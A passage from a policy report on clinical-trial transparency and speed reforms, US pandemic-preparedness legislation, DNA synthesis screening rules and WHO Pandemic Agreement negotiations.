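The FDA begins enforcement with a private warning, called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does nothing, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act before it risks a fine. Wicks and Clissold reported that by April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page showed no fine against any of the eight recipients. Two of them were individual doctors, and none was a giant drug company. In October the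 agency sent two more formal notices, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The notices seem to get attention, since six of the eight entries record a response letter within a year, but the FDA has sent very few. In March 2026 it sent reminders, which carried no penalty, to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results.

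AllTrials, a campaign Goldacre helped found in Britain in 2013, took on part of the work. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) argued for audits to hold individual sponsors and researchers to account. The campaign's website, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists each American trial with overdue results and its sponsor, ranks sponsors by their record, and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. It was still publishing updates in November 2026.

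The campaign could do this because the 2007 law makes sponsors file the dates that show whether they are late, and holds them responsible for the accuracy of their entries. Lawmakers who want AI companies to publish safety information could easily copy these requirements. The evidence that publicity changes behaviour is mixed. The American tracker was already running in 2018, when the share of trials reported on time stopped rising. In Britain, where members of Parliament used a similar European tracker to question universities, reporting improved markedly.

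Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-led group, also petitioned the FDA. The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*). The duty to report has survived several changes of government, but enforcement has depended on what each set of FDA officials chose to do.

### What RECOVERY did differently

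The campaign for faster trials draws heavily on a British example. In March 2020 doctors were treating COVID-19 with many drugs without good evidence for any of them. Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University set up the RECOVERY trial, which enrolled its first patient nine days after they drafted its protocol, the plan for the trial.

They kept the work for hospital staff to a minimum. A doctor or nurse explained the trial, obtained consent and entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. Staff filled in one short form when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days in the trial, and the researchers took much of the rest from National Health Service records. This design, called a platform trial, compared the drugs with the same usual-care group and let the researchers drop or add drugs during the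 trial. About 175 hospitals took part, and by June they had enrolled more than 11,000 patients.

The best-known result was for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. Within 28 days, 22.9 per cent of the 2,104 patients given it died, compared with 25.7 per cent of the 4,321 who received usual care alone.

| Breathing support when the patient joined | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care |
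|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The drug saved about one life for every eight patients on ventilators. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have been worse off, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers announced the result on 16 June 2020, less than 100 days after they began, and British hospitals adopted the treatment at once. They also published their negative results, including the finding that hydroxychloroquine, which President Trump had promoted, did not reduce deaths.

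The trial's size mattered as much as its speed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 25.7 to 22.9 per cent, researchers need about 3,700 patients in each group. With 200 in each, the chance would be about 10 per cent. RECOVERY could enrol so many patients because it collected little data on each one.

Parts of this will be hard to copy in other trials. Britain has a national health service, and its chief medical officers urged hospitals to join. Death within 28 days is quick to measure and leaves little room for bias, even though doctors and patients knew who was receiving which drug. Dexamethasone's side effects were already familiar. A company testing a new Alzheimer's drug has to follow patients for years, judge small changes in memory and watch for harms not seen before.

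### Clinical trial abundance and Operation TrialBlazer

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has promoted a set of proposals for running more trials at lower cost, under the name "clinical trial abundance". Its contributors, including the writer Ruxandra Teslo and the physician Willy Chertman, argue that laboratories produce plenty of possible drugs but only tests in people show which ones work. Their proposals include shorter consent forms, a single ethics review for each trial, less exhaustive data checks, easier ways to pay participants, lighter requirements for the earliest trials, and public money for large, simple trials like RECOVERY.

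Competition with China created an opportunity to turn these ideas into policy. On 22 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, announced a plan to speed up American trials. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) reports that China overtook the United States in phase 1 trials in 2021 and in all registered trials in 2024, when it had 39 per cent of the world total. Companies also take early trials to Australia, where they can start one within 70 days of submitting a final protocol.

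The department itself says the FDA's formal review causes little of the American delay. A company may start its first trial 30 days after the agency receives its application, a wait similar to that in China and Australia. But ethics approval and contract negotiations with hospitals can add up to 13 months. Companies also spend many months preparing data that the FDA does not need at that stage, because the agency has never stated its requirements clearly. The plan therefore includes clearer instructions on manufacturing data, less animal testing, and a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications. The FDA launched the pilot on 15 September (Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

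Two weeks later the department's research agency, ARPA-H, announced a programme called SURPASS. It will pay teams over five years to test drugs in trials without separate phases, with fewer patients and analysis of the data as it arrives. Its manager suggested targets of a tenfold cut in the cost of clinical development and at least a halving of the time, according to Owens (2026), in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*.

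Very little of this is law. The table compares the main changes with the disclosure rules.

| Measure | Legal form | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to post trial results | Statute, 2007 | Persuade Congress to repeal it, or neglect to enforce it |
| Details of which trials must report | Regulation, 2016 | Write a new regulation after public comment |
| One ethics board for company trials at several sites | Regulation, not yet written | Drop the plan |
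| Approval on one good trial plus supporting evidence | Draft guidance, under a power Congress gave the FDA in 1997 | Withdraw the guidance and ask for two trials |
| Less animal and manufacturing data before phase 1 | Mostly draft guidance and web pages | Withdraw or rewrite them |
| Application pilot and SURPASS | Agency programmes | Close them or stop funding them |

The ethics-board change would probably last longest, but BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that writing such a regulation can take more than a year. Guidance is faster because it isn't binding, but that also makes it risky for a company to plan a ten-year research programme around it. The FDA had changed leaders by September 2026, three months after the launch. Members of Congress have their own proposals and could attach some of these measures to the 2027 renewal of user fees.

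### Would faster trials give weaker evidence?

Whether faster trials produce weaker evidence depends on what the reformers cut. A single ethics review or a standard hospital contract saves months without removing a patient from the trial. Cutting the number of patients reduces what a trial can show, especially about harm, and RECOVERY doesn't support doing so, because it was a large trial. If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred, and a drug that millions of people take could then injure tens of thousands.

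Draft guidance on approval after a single good trial raises a similar concern (Spencer Fane's *Operation Trailblazer Launches to Restore U.S. Leadership to Clinical Trials*). A second trial guards against luck and against mistakes specific to the first. Supporters reply that one large, well-run trial can be more convincing than two small ones, and the FDA would still ask for supporting evidence, such as data on how the drug works.

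Regulators often hope that studies done after approval will fill gaps in the evidence. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found many of these studies behind schedule or overdue. But a study that RAPS reported in July 2026 found that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. Both findings can be true if most companies finish late, while patients are already taking the drugs.

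Others doubt that the plan will save much time. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) treated the promised saving of six to twelve months as a goal that nobody has yet demonstrated. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of a company that uses AI to plan trials, said that faster regulation does not guarantee scientific success and that companies often design their trials badly. HHS's own research partly supports him, since it found that 45 per cent of changes to trial protocols were at least partly avoidable.

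## Pandemic preparedness in the US Congress

Drug companies develop medicines they expect to sell. Hardly anyone buys an anthrax treatment in a normal year, or a vaccine against a virus that has not yet spread, so a government that wants these products ready has to pay for them in advance. The US Congress agreed to do so after the anthrax letters of 2001, and in 2006 it created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) for this purpose. Covid-19 was a far greater shock, killing more than a million Americans, but Congress funded almost none of the preparedness plan, costing about $65 billion, that the White House proposed in September 2021.

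### After the anthrax letters

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to newsrooms and two senators. Five people died, 17 others fell ill, and the Senate closed one of its office buildings for three months.

Biodefence specialists had prepared their case before the anthrax letters arrived. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. In June 2001 the centre helped run Dark Winter, an exercise in which former officials failed to contain a simulated smallpox attack. That autumn Henderson went to run a new preparedness office in the health department. Haas thought that moves of this kind prolong an expert network's influence.

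President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield in January 2003, and it became law in July 2004 after votes of 99 to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 2 in the House. To guarantee companies a buyer, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years and let the health department agree to buy a product up to eight years before its likely approval. The law also let the FDA authorise unapproved products in an emergency, a power it later used for the first Covid vaccines.

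The administration, both parties and the biotechnology lobby backed BioShield. Legislators already paid for weapons they hoped never to use and could see a vaccine stockpile the same way, especially after an attack on their own offices. The law imposed no new duties on companies. In Wilson's terms this was client politics, because a few firms stood to win contracts, taxpayers shared a small cost, and no organised group had a reason to block the law.

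BioShield's first large contract failed. In 2004 the health department promised VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. BioShield paid only on delivery, VaxGen could not make a stable product on time, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006. That month Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), which created BARDA to help pay for the expensive late stages of development.

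By then the coalition was wider. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), a retrospective by ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, traces PAHPA partly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) adds the fear of bird flu that year, when several reviews found state and local health departments unready for a deadly outbreak. PAHPA therefore renewed grants to those departments and to hospitals, which gave people in every state a reason to support it. Senator Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, led the bill with Democratic support, and both chambers passed it without a recorded vote.

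Critics objected to an early draft that would have exempted BARDA from freedom-of-information law altogether. The final act protected a narrower class of sensitive information and gave that protection an expiry date.

The Center for Health Security (2025), the successor to Henderson's centre, counts 95 products that BARDA has helped through FDA approval, licensing or clearance. Some might have reached the market anyway, though few companies would have developed a smallpox drug without a government buyer. Congress renewed PAHPA in 2013 and 2019, each time adding provisions in response to the latest outbreaks.

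### The $65 billion plan

President Biden first asked for preparedness money in March 2021, as part of an infrastructure proposal. In September his science adviser, Eric Lander, presented a larger plan costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. The biggest share, $24.2 billion, was for vaccines, and the aim was to design, test and review one within 100 days of spotting a new threat. Lander compared the effort to the Apollo programme and wanted at least $15 billion to start it.

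Democrats put the request into Build Back Better, which they planned to pass without Republican votes through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. They had 50 senators and needed all of their votes. Preparedness competed with child care, health insurance and climate programmes for money in a bill that party leaders kept cutting to satisfy a few centrists.

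| Date | Measure | Money for preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Biden's infrastructure proposal | $30 billion over four years |
| September 2021 | White House preparedness plan | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years |
| November 2021 | Build Back Better, as the House passed it | About $10 billion, most of it for general public health |
| August 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act, the smaller bill that replaced it | None |
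| December 2022 | Annual spending law | About $365 million more than the year before for BARDA, BioShield and the national stockpile |

The last figure is for a single year. Spread evenly, the White House plan would have cost $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year, so the increase was about 4 to 6 per cent of that annual cost.

Senator Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, ended Build Back Better in December 2021 by refusing to vote for it. The following March, Biden asked for more pandemic preparedness money in his budget, $88 billion over five years, but Congress ignored the request. That month, House leaders also dropped $15.6 billion for the continuing Covid response from a spending bill. Republicans had insisted on taking the money from earlier relief funds, and some Democrats refused to take it from their own states.

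### The PREVENT Pandemics Act

The law that did pass came from the Senate health committee. Burr wrote the PREVENT Pandemics Act with Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, and the committee approved it 20 to 2 in March 2022. In December Congress attached it to the same spending law that tightened accelerated approval for drugs.

The act created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate the agencies and required Senate confirmation for future directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the Congressional Research Service, it also wrote into law some programmes that agencies had started with emergency money, including outbreak forecasting and work on medical supply chains.

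The act was small because it had to attract Republican votes, and reorganising agencies was what the two parties could agree on. Many Republicans blamed the CDC for the response to Covid and many Democrats blamed the Trump White House, so both could vote for a new office and a more accountable CDC director. The act authorised programmes but left most of the money to later budgets. Negotiators also dropped a proposal for an independent commission on the Covid response, modelled on the one that investigated the 11 September attacks.

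### Guarding Against Pandemics

The most visible new group lobbying for the larger sums was Guarding Against Pandemics. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional aide, founded it in 2020, and his brother Sam, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, supplied most of its money. Both brothers were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good and has long treated pandemics as a neglected danger. According to the Washington Post, the brothers and their network spent at least $70 million on pandemic causes in little more than a year.

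In 2022 Protect Our Future, a political committee Sam financed, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn had worked on pandemic and AI policy but had never run for office, and his rivals made the outside money an issue. In May he lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, by about 37 per cent to 18. The committee had spent more than $700 for each vote he received. Salinas still went on to help the cause. In 2025 she sponsored a bipartisan bill on standards for screening synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins' *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026).

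FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Gabe Bankman-Fried left Guarding Against Pandemics, which had lost its main source of money, and politicians hurried to return his brother Sam's donations or give them to charity. A jury convicted Sam of fraud a year later. Prosecutors alleged that he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations.

The PREVENT Pandemics Act still became law seven weeks after FTX collapsed. The collapse did not cause the failure of the $65 billion plan, because Build Back Better had died eleven months earlier, while FTX was still rich. But it did hurt later campaigns, because no lobby of similar size was working on pandemic preparedness when PAHPA came up for renewal in 2023.

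### The lapse of 2023

Most of PAHPA's time-limited provisions expired at the end of September 2023. Many were authorisations of appropriations, which state how much Congress may spend on a programme but do not provide the money. Congress can fund a programme without a current authorisation, and it kept funding the grants to states and hospitals.

A few powers did have expiry dates, and Congress has extended them through a series of temporary laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026) lists seven that end on 31 December 2026. They include the protection for BARDA's sensitive information, an antitrust exemption for companies that confer with the government on emergency products, and the power to hire extra disaster medical staff quickly.

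In January 2023 a senior Republican aide told Axios (2023) they were "dubious" about a bipartisan renewal. Committees in both chambers approved bills that year, but the Senate's also covered drug shortages, compensation for vaccine injuries and laboratory safety. *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* (Axios, 2024) reports that House Republicans wanted a narrower bill, while House Democrats wanted to give the FDA more power over shortages. A group of organisations including the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, asked for a simple five-year renewal. Negotiators put a compromise into a spending bill in December 2024, but President-elect Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill, and its shorter replacement left out the renewal.

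An expiry date puts pressure on Congress only when an organised group would lose something if the law lapsed. Drug user fees and the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) both have expiry dates. The FDA and the drug companies press Congress to renew the fees. When PAHPA lapsed, the grants still arrived, and few people outside the agencies noticed.

On 24 November 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced another renewal bill. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), published by Trahan's office, attributes uncertainty among health agencies and their suppliers to the lapse. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so the bill will almost certainly have to be reintroduced in the next one.

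### An office without staff and cancelled vaccines

The new White House office never had its own budget. Its first director, Paul Friedrichs, estimated that its full duties would cost about $6.8 million, Goodman reports in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*. Congress never set that money aside, so other agencies lent the office staff and kept paying them. Accounts of its peak size range from 15 to just over 20 people. They coordinated the response to bird flu and wrote a playbook for future outbreaks.

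A former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that the second Trump administration inherited six staff, all of whom had left by the end of June 2025. Because a statute created the office, the president cannot legally abolish it, but he does not have to staff it. The administration appointed one official to lead it in July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in Congo, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. The White House told critics that three of its policy councils were jointly handling preparedness.

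BARDA kept its funding but changed how it spent it. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a contract of about $590 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. In August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended 22 BARDA projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the most widely used Covid vaccines. Kennedy argued that these vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. Many vaccine researchers replied that mRNA vaccines had prevented huge numbers of deaths and that no other method produces a new vaccine as quickly. American Oversight, a watchdog group, has criticised staff cuts at health agencies and delays to public health grants.

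Specialists inside the government still think it spends far too little on preparedness. In July 2026, federal health agencies published a joint budget in which they asked for $53.3 billion over three years, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The difference is about $11 billion a year, more than the Biden plan would have cost annually. The budget reflects the agencies' professional judgment and does not commit anyone to fund it.

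### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, and somebody could use it to rebuild a dangerous virus. To guard against this, a company can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook, New York, made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how a Guardian reporter bought a short fragment of the smallpox genome in 2006 for delivery to a house in London.

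Seven companies in the industry formed a consortium in 2006, partly because they thought a smallpox law Congress had passed in 2004 was badly drafted. According to Epstein and colleagues, they wanted sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong. The government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010, but companies that skipped screening could still undercut those that paid for it, which helps explain why leading producers now support making it compulsory.

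In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned start date as 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. The same order set deadlines for new rules on risky virus research. A former official told NOTUS that those deadlines had been missed because the responsible White House staff kept changing.

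The replacement for the screening rules came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists, describes a stricter system than the one it replaced:

- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of the genetic code.
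- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, will test the screening tools, where the old rules let suppliers vouch for themselves.
- Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse jobs that an approved tool has not cleared.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it does not cover buyers who receive no federal money, and they do an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens. A later president can rewrite the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding.

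Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which Mehta and Hopkins call the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has its own version, H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, and it wants the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year.

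Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly written rule could protect large companies from competitors, because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Screening against a fixed list may also become obsolete as AI tools design harmful sequences unlike any on it. Neither problem has produced organised opposition, so this bill is much easier to pass than most. Its main obstacle is finding time in a Congress that passes few laws.

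### Why Covid led to so little

The PREVENT Pandemics Act became law about 33 months after the national emergency over Covid began, and BioShield had taken about as long after the anthrax letters. Congress was still willing to pass a law but not to spend much money, and it refused $15.6 billion in March 2022. Fatigue, the usual explanation, fits that refusal but not the pace of legislation.

Party division explains more. Build Back Better needed every Democratic senator, so one refusal was enough to defeat it. Both parties had supported buying vaccines without argument in 2004, but Covid made vaccines a partisan issue, which made the 2025 cancellations politically possible. Yet the parties did not divide over preparedness in general. The committee vote on the PREVENT Pandemics Act was 20 to 2, and the dispute that stalled PAHPA's renewal was mostly about drug shortages.

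Pandemic preparedness lacked a standing constituency, and this explanation fits the most evidence. In the Build Back Better talks, parents and unions backed child care, but the people a better vaccine programme would save in a future pandemic did not know who they were. State health departments, hospitals and manufacturers spoke up for the programmes that kept their money after 2023. The White House office had only borrowed staff, and it emptied within months. Organised supporters are not always enough, since Moderna could not stop a health secretary who distrusted its product from cancelling its contract.

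Relying on a single funder made that weakness worse. Guarding Against Pandemics could pay for lobbyists and advertisements, but it had no members in Oregon or elsewhere who would continue without the money. The pandemic lobby lost its funder in its third year. California's housing activists could keep going after two defeats because they had local volunteers and several sources of funds.

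## The WHO Pandemic Agreement

While Congress was declining to pay for pandemic preparedness at home, governments were negotiating a treaty on it at the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but no country can sign it until they agree on how to exchange samples of dangerous pathogens for a share of the resulting vaccines and medicines. Smaller changes to WHO's older health rules took effect that September because they applied automatically to countries that did nothing.

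### From the 2021 call to the vote

In March 2021 political leaders from every region called for a treaty binding countries to prevent and respond to pandemics together. The European Council, where the heads of EU governments meet, led the call, according to the Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026). WHO appointed the panel, a group of former political leaders and health specialists, in 2020 to review the response to Covid. In December 2021 the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members vote, set up a body to write the treaty. The negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline, and the Assembly gave them up to another year.

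*Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), a periodical from Geneva's Graduate Institute, describes the last week of bargaining. Developing countries won one of their main demands, a fixed share of each participating manufacturer's output during a pandemic. Delegates worked for more than 24 hours on the final day, and their last dispute was over technology transfer, specifically whether drug companies should share their manufacturing know-how only if they chose to. The companies' home governments largely prevailed, since the final text calls for transfer "as mutually agreed" and a footnote defines that phrase as "willingly undertaken".

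Treaties of this kind usually pass without a vote, but Slovakia insisted on one. Le Poidevin (2025), in *World Health Organization members vote in favour of global pandemic agreement*, reported that Slovakia's prime minister, a sceptic about Covid vaccines, had told his delegation to challenge the text. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved it by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions. Nearly 60 of WHO's 194 members took no part in the vote. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

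Italy, Poland, Russia, Israel and Iran were among the countries that abstained. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* also lists Egypt, while Third World Network (2025), an advocacy group that follows the talks on behalf of developing countries, lists Guatemala instead. According to Third World Network, some of these governments had not finished their domestic procedures or were waiting for the missing annex, and others disliked the agreement's content.

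### What the Agreement would require

The agreement has 35 articles (WHO, 2025). Countries that join must draw up plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, including those of diseases that jump from animals to people. They must strengthen their drug regulators and set policies for attaching conditions to public research money that help poorer countries get the resulting products in time. They must also report regularly on their progress, and WHO will publish the reports.

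Most of these duties come with qualifiers such as "as appropriate" or "subject to the availability of resources". A country that neglects them would face a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" review that can lead only to non-binding recommendations. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree. After two years, any country may leave by giving a year's notice. The Agreement would therefore be legally binding, but a country that broke it would face almost no consequences.

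The agreement takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth country ratifies it, and only for countries that have ratified it. The only earlier WHO treaty of this type, the 2003 tobacco convention, needed 40 ratifications and took effect 21 months after the Assembly adopted it.

### Pathogens in return for vaccines

The hardest article, number 12, sets up a system called pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Its outline is as follows.

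1. A country finds a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and its laboratories read the genetic sequence.
2. The country shares the sample and the sequence through a system that WHO coordinates.
3. Manufacturers that take part sign binding contracts with WHO.
4. If WHO's director-general declares a pandemic emergency, each of these manufacturers gives WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. At least 10 per cent of its output must be a donation, and WHO can buy the rest at affordable prices.
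5. WHO distributes the products according to risk and need.

A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore aim to set aside 10 million, at least 5 million of them free. A fifth of production would not be an equal share for low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where nearly half of the world's people live, but it would be far more than they could count on in early 2021.

Many of the places where new pathogens are likely to emerge are in poorer states. International law recognises a state's rights over its own biological resources, and an early sample is valuable. *Pathogen Sharing* (Fletcher, 2023) notes that the first Covid vaccines went into production 66 days after a Chinese scientist posted the virus's sequence online. Richer states and their drug companies have the laboratories, the factories and the money to place early orders.

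In this exchange, researchers need the sequence in the first days, but the vaccine comes months later, when every government wants it. By then, a state that has shared its sample has nothing left to withhold. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories in 2007 because a foreign company was using one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led in 2011 to a WHO scheme under which companies promise products in return for samples, but the scheme covers only influenza.

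Companies and their governments, by contrast, fear contracts signed at the research stage. Such a contract places obligations on a firm before it knows whether it will have a product, and a competitor that can get the same sequence from an open database avoids those obligations. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reported that the EU and other industrialised countries warned that rigid contracts would slow research, burden small companies and drive users to bypass the system.

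Governments could not settle this in time for the 2025 Assembly, so they adopted the rest of the text and left the details to an annex, as Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* (2025) explains. They also agreed that nobody could sign the Agreement until the Assembly had adopted the annex, which *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls an uncommon feature in international law. This rule protects poorer states, because richer ones cannot ratify the parts they like and then lose interest in the rest, but it also means that one unsettled article delays the other 34.

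### The annex in 2026

The negotiators were supposed to deliver the annex to the Assembly in May 2026 but could not, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. All WHO members supported the extension, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'*.

In July the negotiators compared two designs. Both would use a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, databases that meet common standards, and a permanent identifier linking each sequence to the sample it came from. Under the African states' "federated" model, samples and raw data would stay with the country or region that provided them. A manufacturer would have to accept that country's terms and sign a contract with WHO before getting access. The EU's "hybrid" model would build on existing laboratories and databases and let each country choose how openly to share.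 *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), a set of slides on the EU's design, says no country would have to share openly.

That promise makes the two models look closer on access than their names suggest. It is harder to settle when a company's obligations begin. In December 2025, more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, proposed standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits from the start. Buder points out that the Assembly's decision in May expressly told negotiators to develop binding contracts, which makes it harder for richer states to rely on voluntary promises.

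In September the argument turned to international emergencies short of a pandemic. Some richer states wanted access to pathogens that might cause such emergencies, but would not promise vaccines at that stage. A delegate from a developing country said that until this changed "we will not be able to take obligations to share pathogen materials" (Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, for Third World Network). Many countries, most of them rich, also wanted states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. The EU feared that a government might find one and not report it. Other states wanted to assess the risk first, arguing that some new viruses found in remote animal populations pose no immediate risk to people.

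The African group told the next round of talks, in November, that nobody would trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Some had argued that companies can usually get a sequence somewhere anyway, and Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that this is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged delegates to settle for a system that works and improve it later (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). He also cited a recent UN declaration as proof of strong political support, but The Jerusalem Post's *US, EU reject UN General Assembly internation pandemic collaboration treaty* reported that the United States and the EU had rejected the declaration.

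After two weeks, the talks' Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The negotiators still had no agreed annex, and they now aim to finish it for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). Ratification has therefore not begun. If the Assembly adopts the annex then, and the Agreement takes effect as quickly as the tobacco convention did, it will be in force in early 2029, nearly eight years after the leaders' call.

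WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so developing countries might be able to outvote the EU. They would gain little by doing so, because a system without the countries that have vaccine factories would have few vaccines to distribute.

### Opting out instead of ratifying

The International Health Regulations are WHO's main binding rules on outbreaks, and governments last rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. They require states to report serious health events and allow the director-general to declare an international emergency. In January 2022 the United States, which was hostile to a new treaty, proposed amending the regulations. Other governments sent in more than 300 proposals, and the Assembly adopted a much shorter set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024.

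Amendments to the regulations follow a different procedure from a treaty. Once the director-general notifies states of a change, each has ten months to reject it or register a reservation, and any state that does neither is bound by it. The British government reviewed the amendments in that time and accepted them all, according to a written answer published by the UK Parliament.

| | Pandemic Agreement | 2024 amendments |
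|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 20 May 2025 | 1 June 2024 |
| If a government does nothing | The rules do not bind it | The rules bind it |
| Took effect | Not yet; needs the annex and 60 ratifications | 19 September 2025 for most states |
| States outside | All | 11 that rejected the amendments |

The 11 were a small minority of the nearly 200 states that the regulations cover. Seven, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, rejected the amendments because their constitutions require parliament to approve new obligations first, and they are expected to join later. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States had political objections. The Assembly had contributed to the problem in 2022 by cutting the time for rejecting amendments from 18 months to 10.

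The amendments also passed more easily because they required less of governments. They create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. Developing countries had asked for a new fund but got a mechanism to coordinate existing money. They also got a committee that discusses how well states apply the rules but cannot punish anyone. An opt-out procedure can turn a modest agreement into law quickly, but it would not have settled who gets vaccines first.

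### The sovereignty campaign and the American withdrawal

The treaty's opponents, mostly on the political right, claimed that it would let WHO impose lockdowns and vaccine mandates on sovereign countries. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to reject both the treaty and the amendments. They said that any such agreement must go to the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. That requirement has also stopped arms control treaties.

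WHO replied that the claim was false, and the negotiators addressed it in the text. Under Article 22, the agreement gives WHO no authority to change a country's laws or to make it ban travellers, require vaccination or impose a lockdown, so the claim about lockdowns is wrong. Critics have a better argument about the director-general's power to declare a pandemic emergency. A declaration would trigger the companies' duty to hand over products, though that duty would come from contracts the companies had signed.

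On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and to stop negotiating the treaty and the amendments. The withdrawal took effect a year later. On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, his administration formally rejected the amendments, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025), which quotes Reuters. The United States had started that round of amendments three and a half years earlier, under President Biden.

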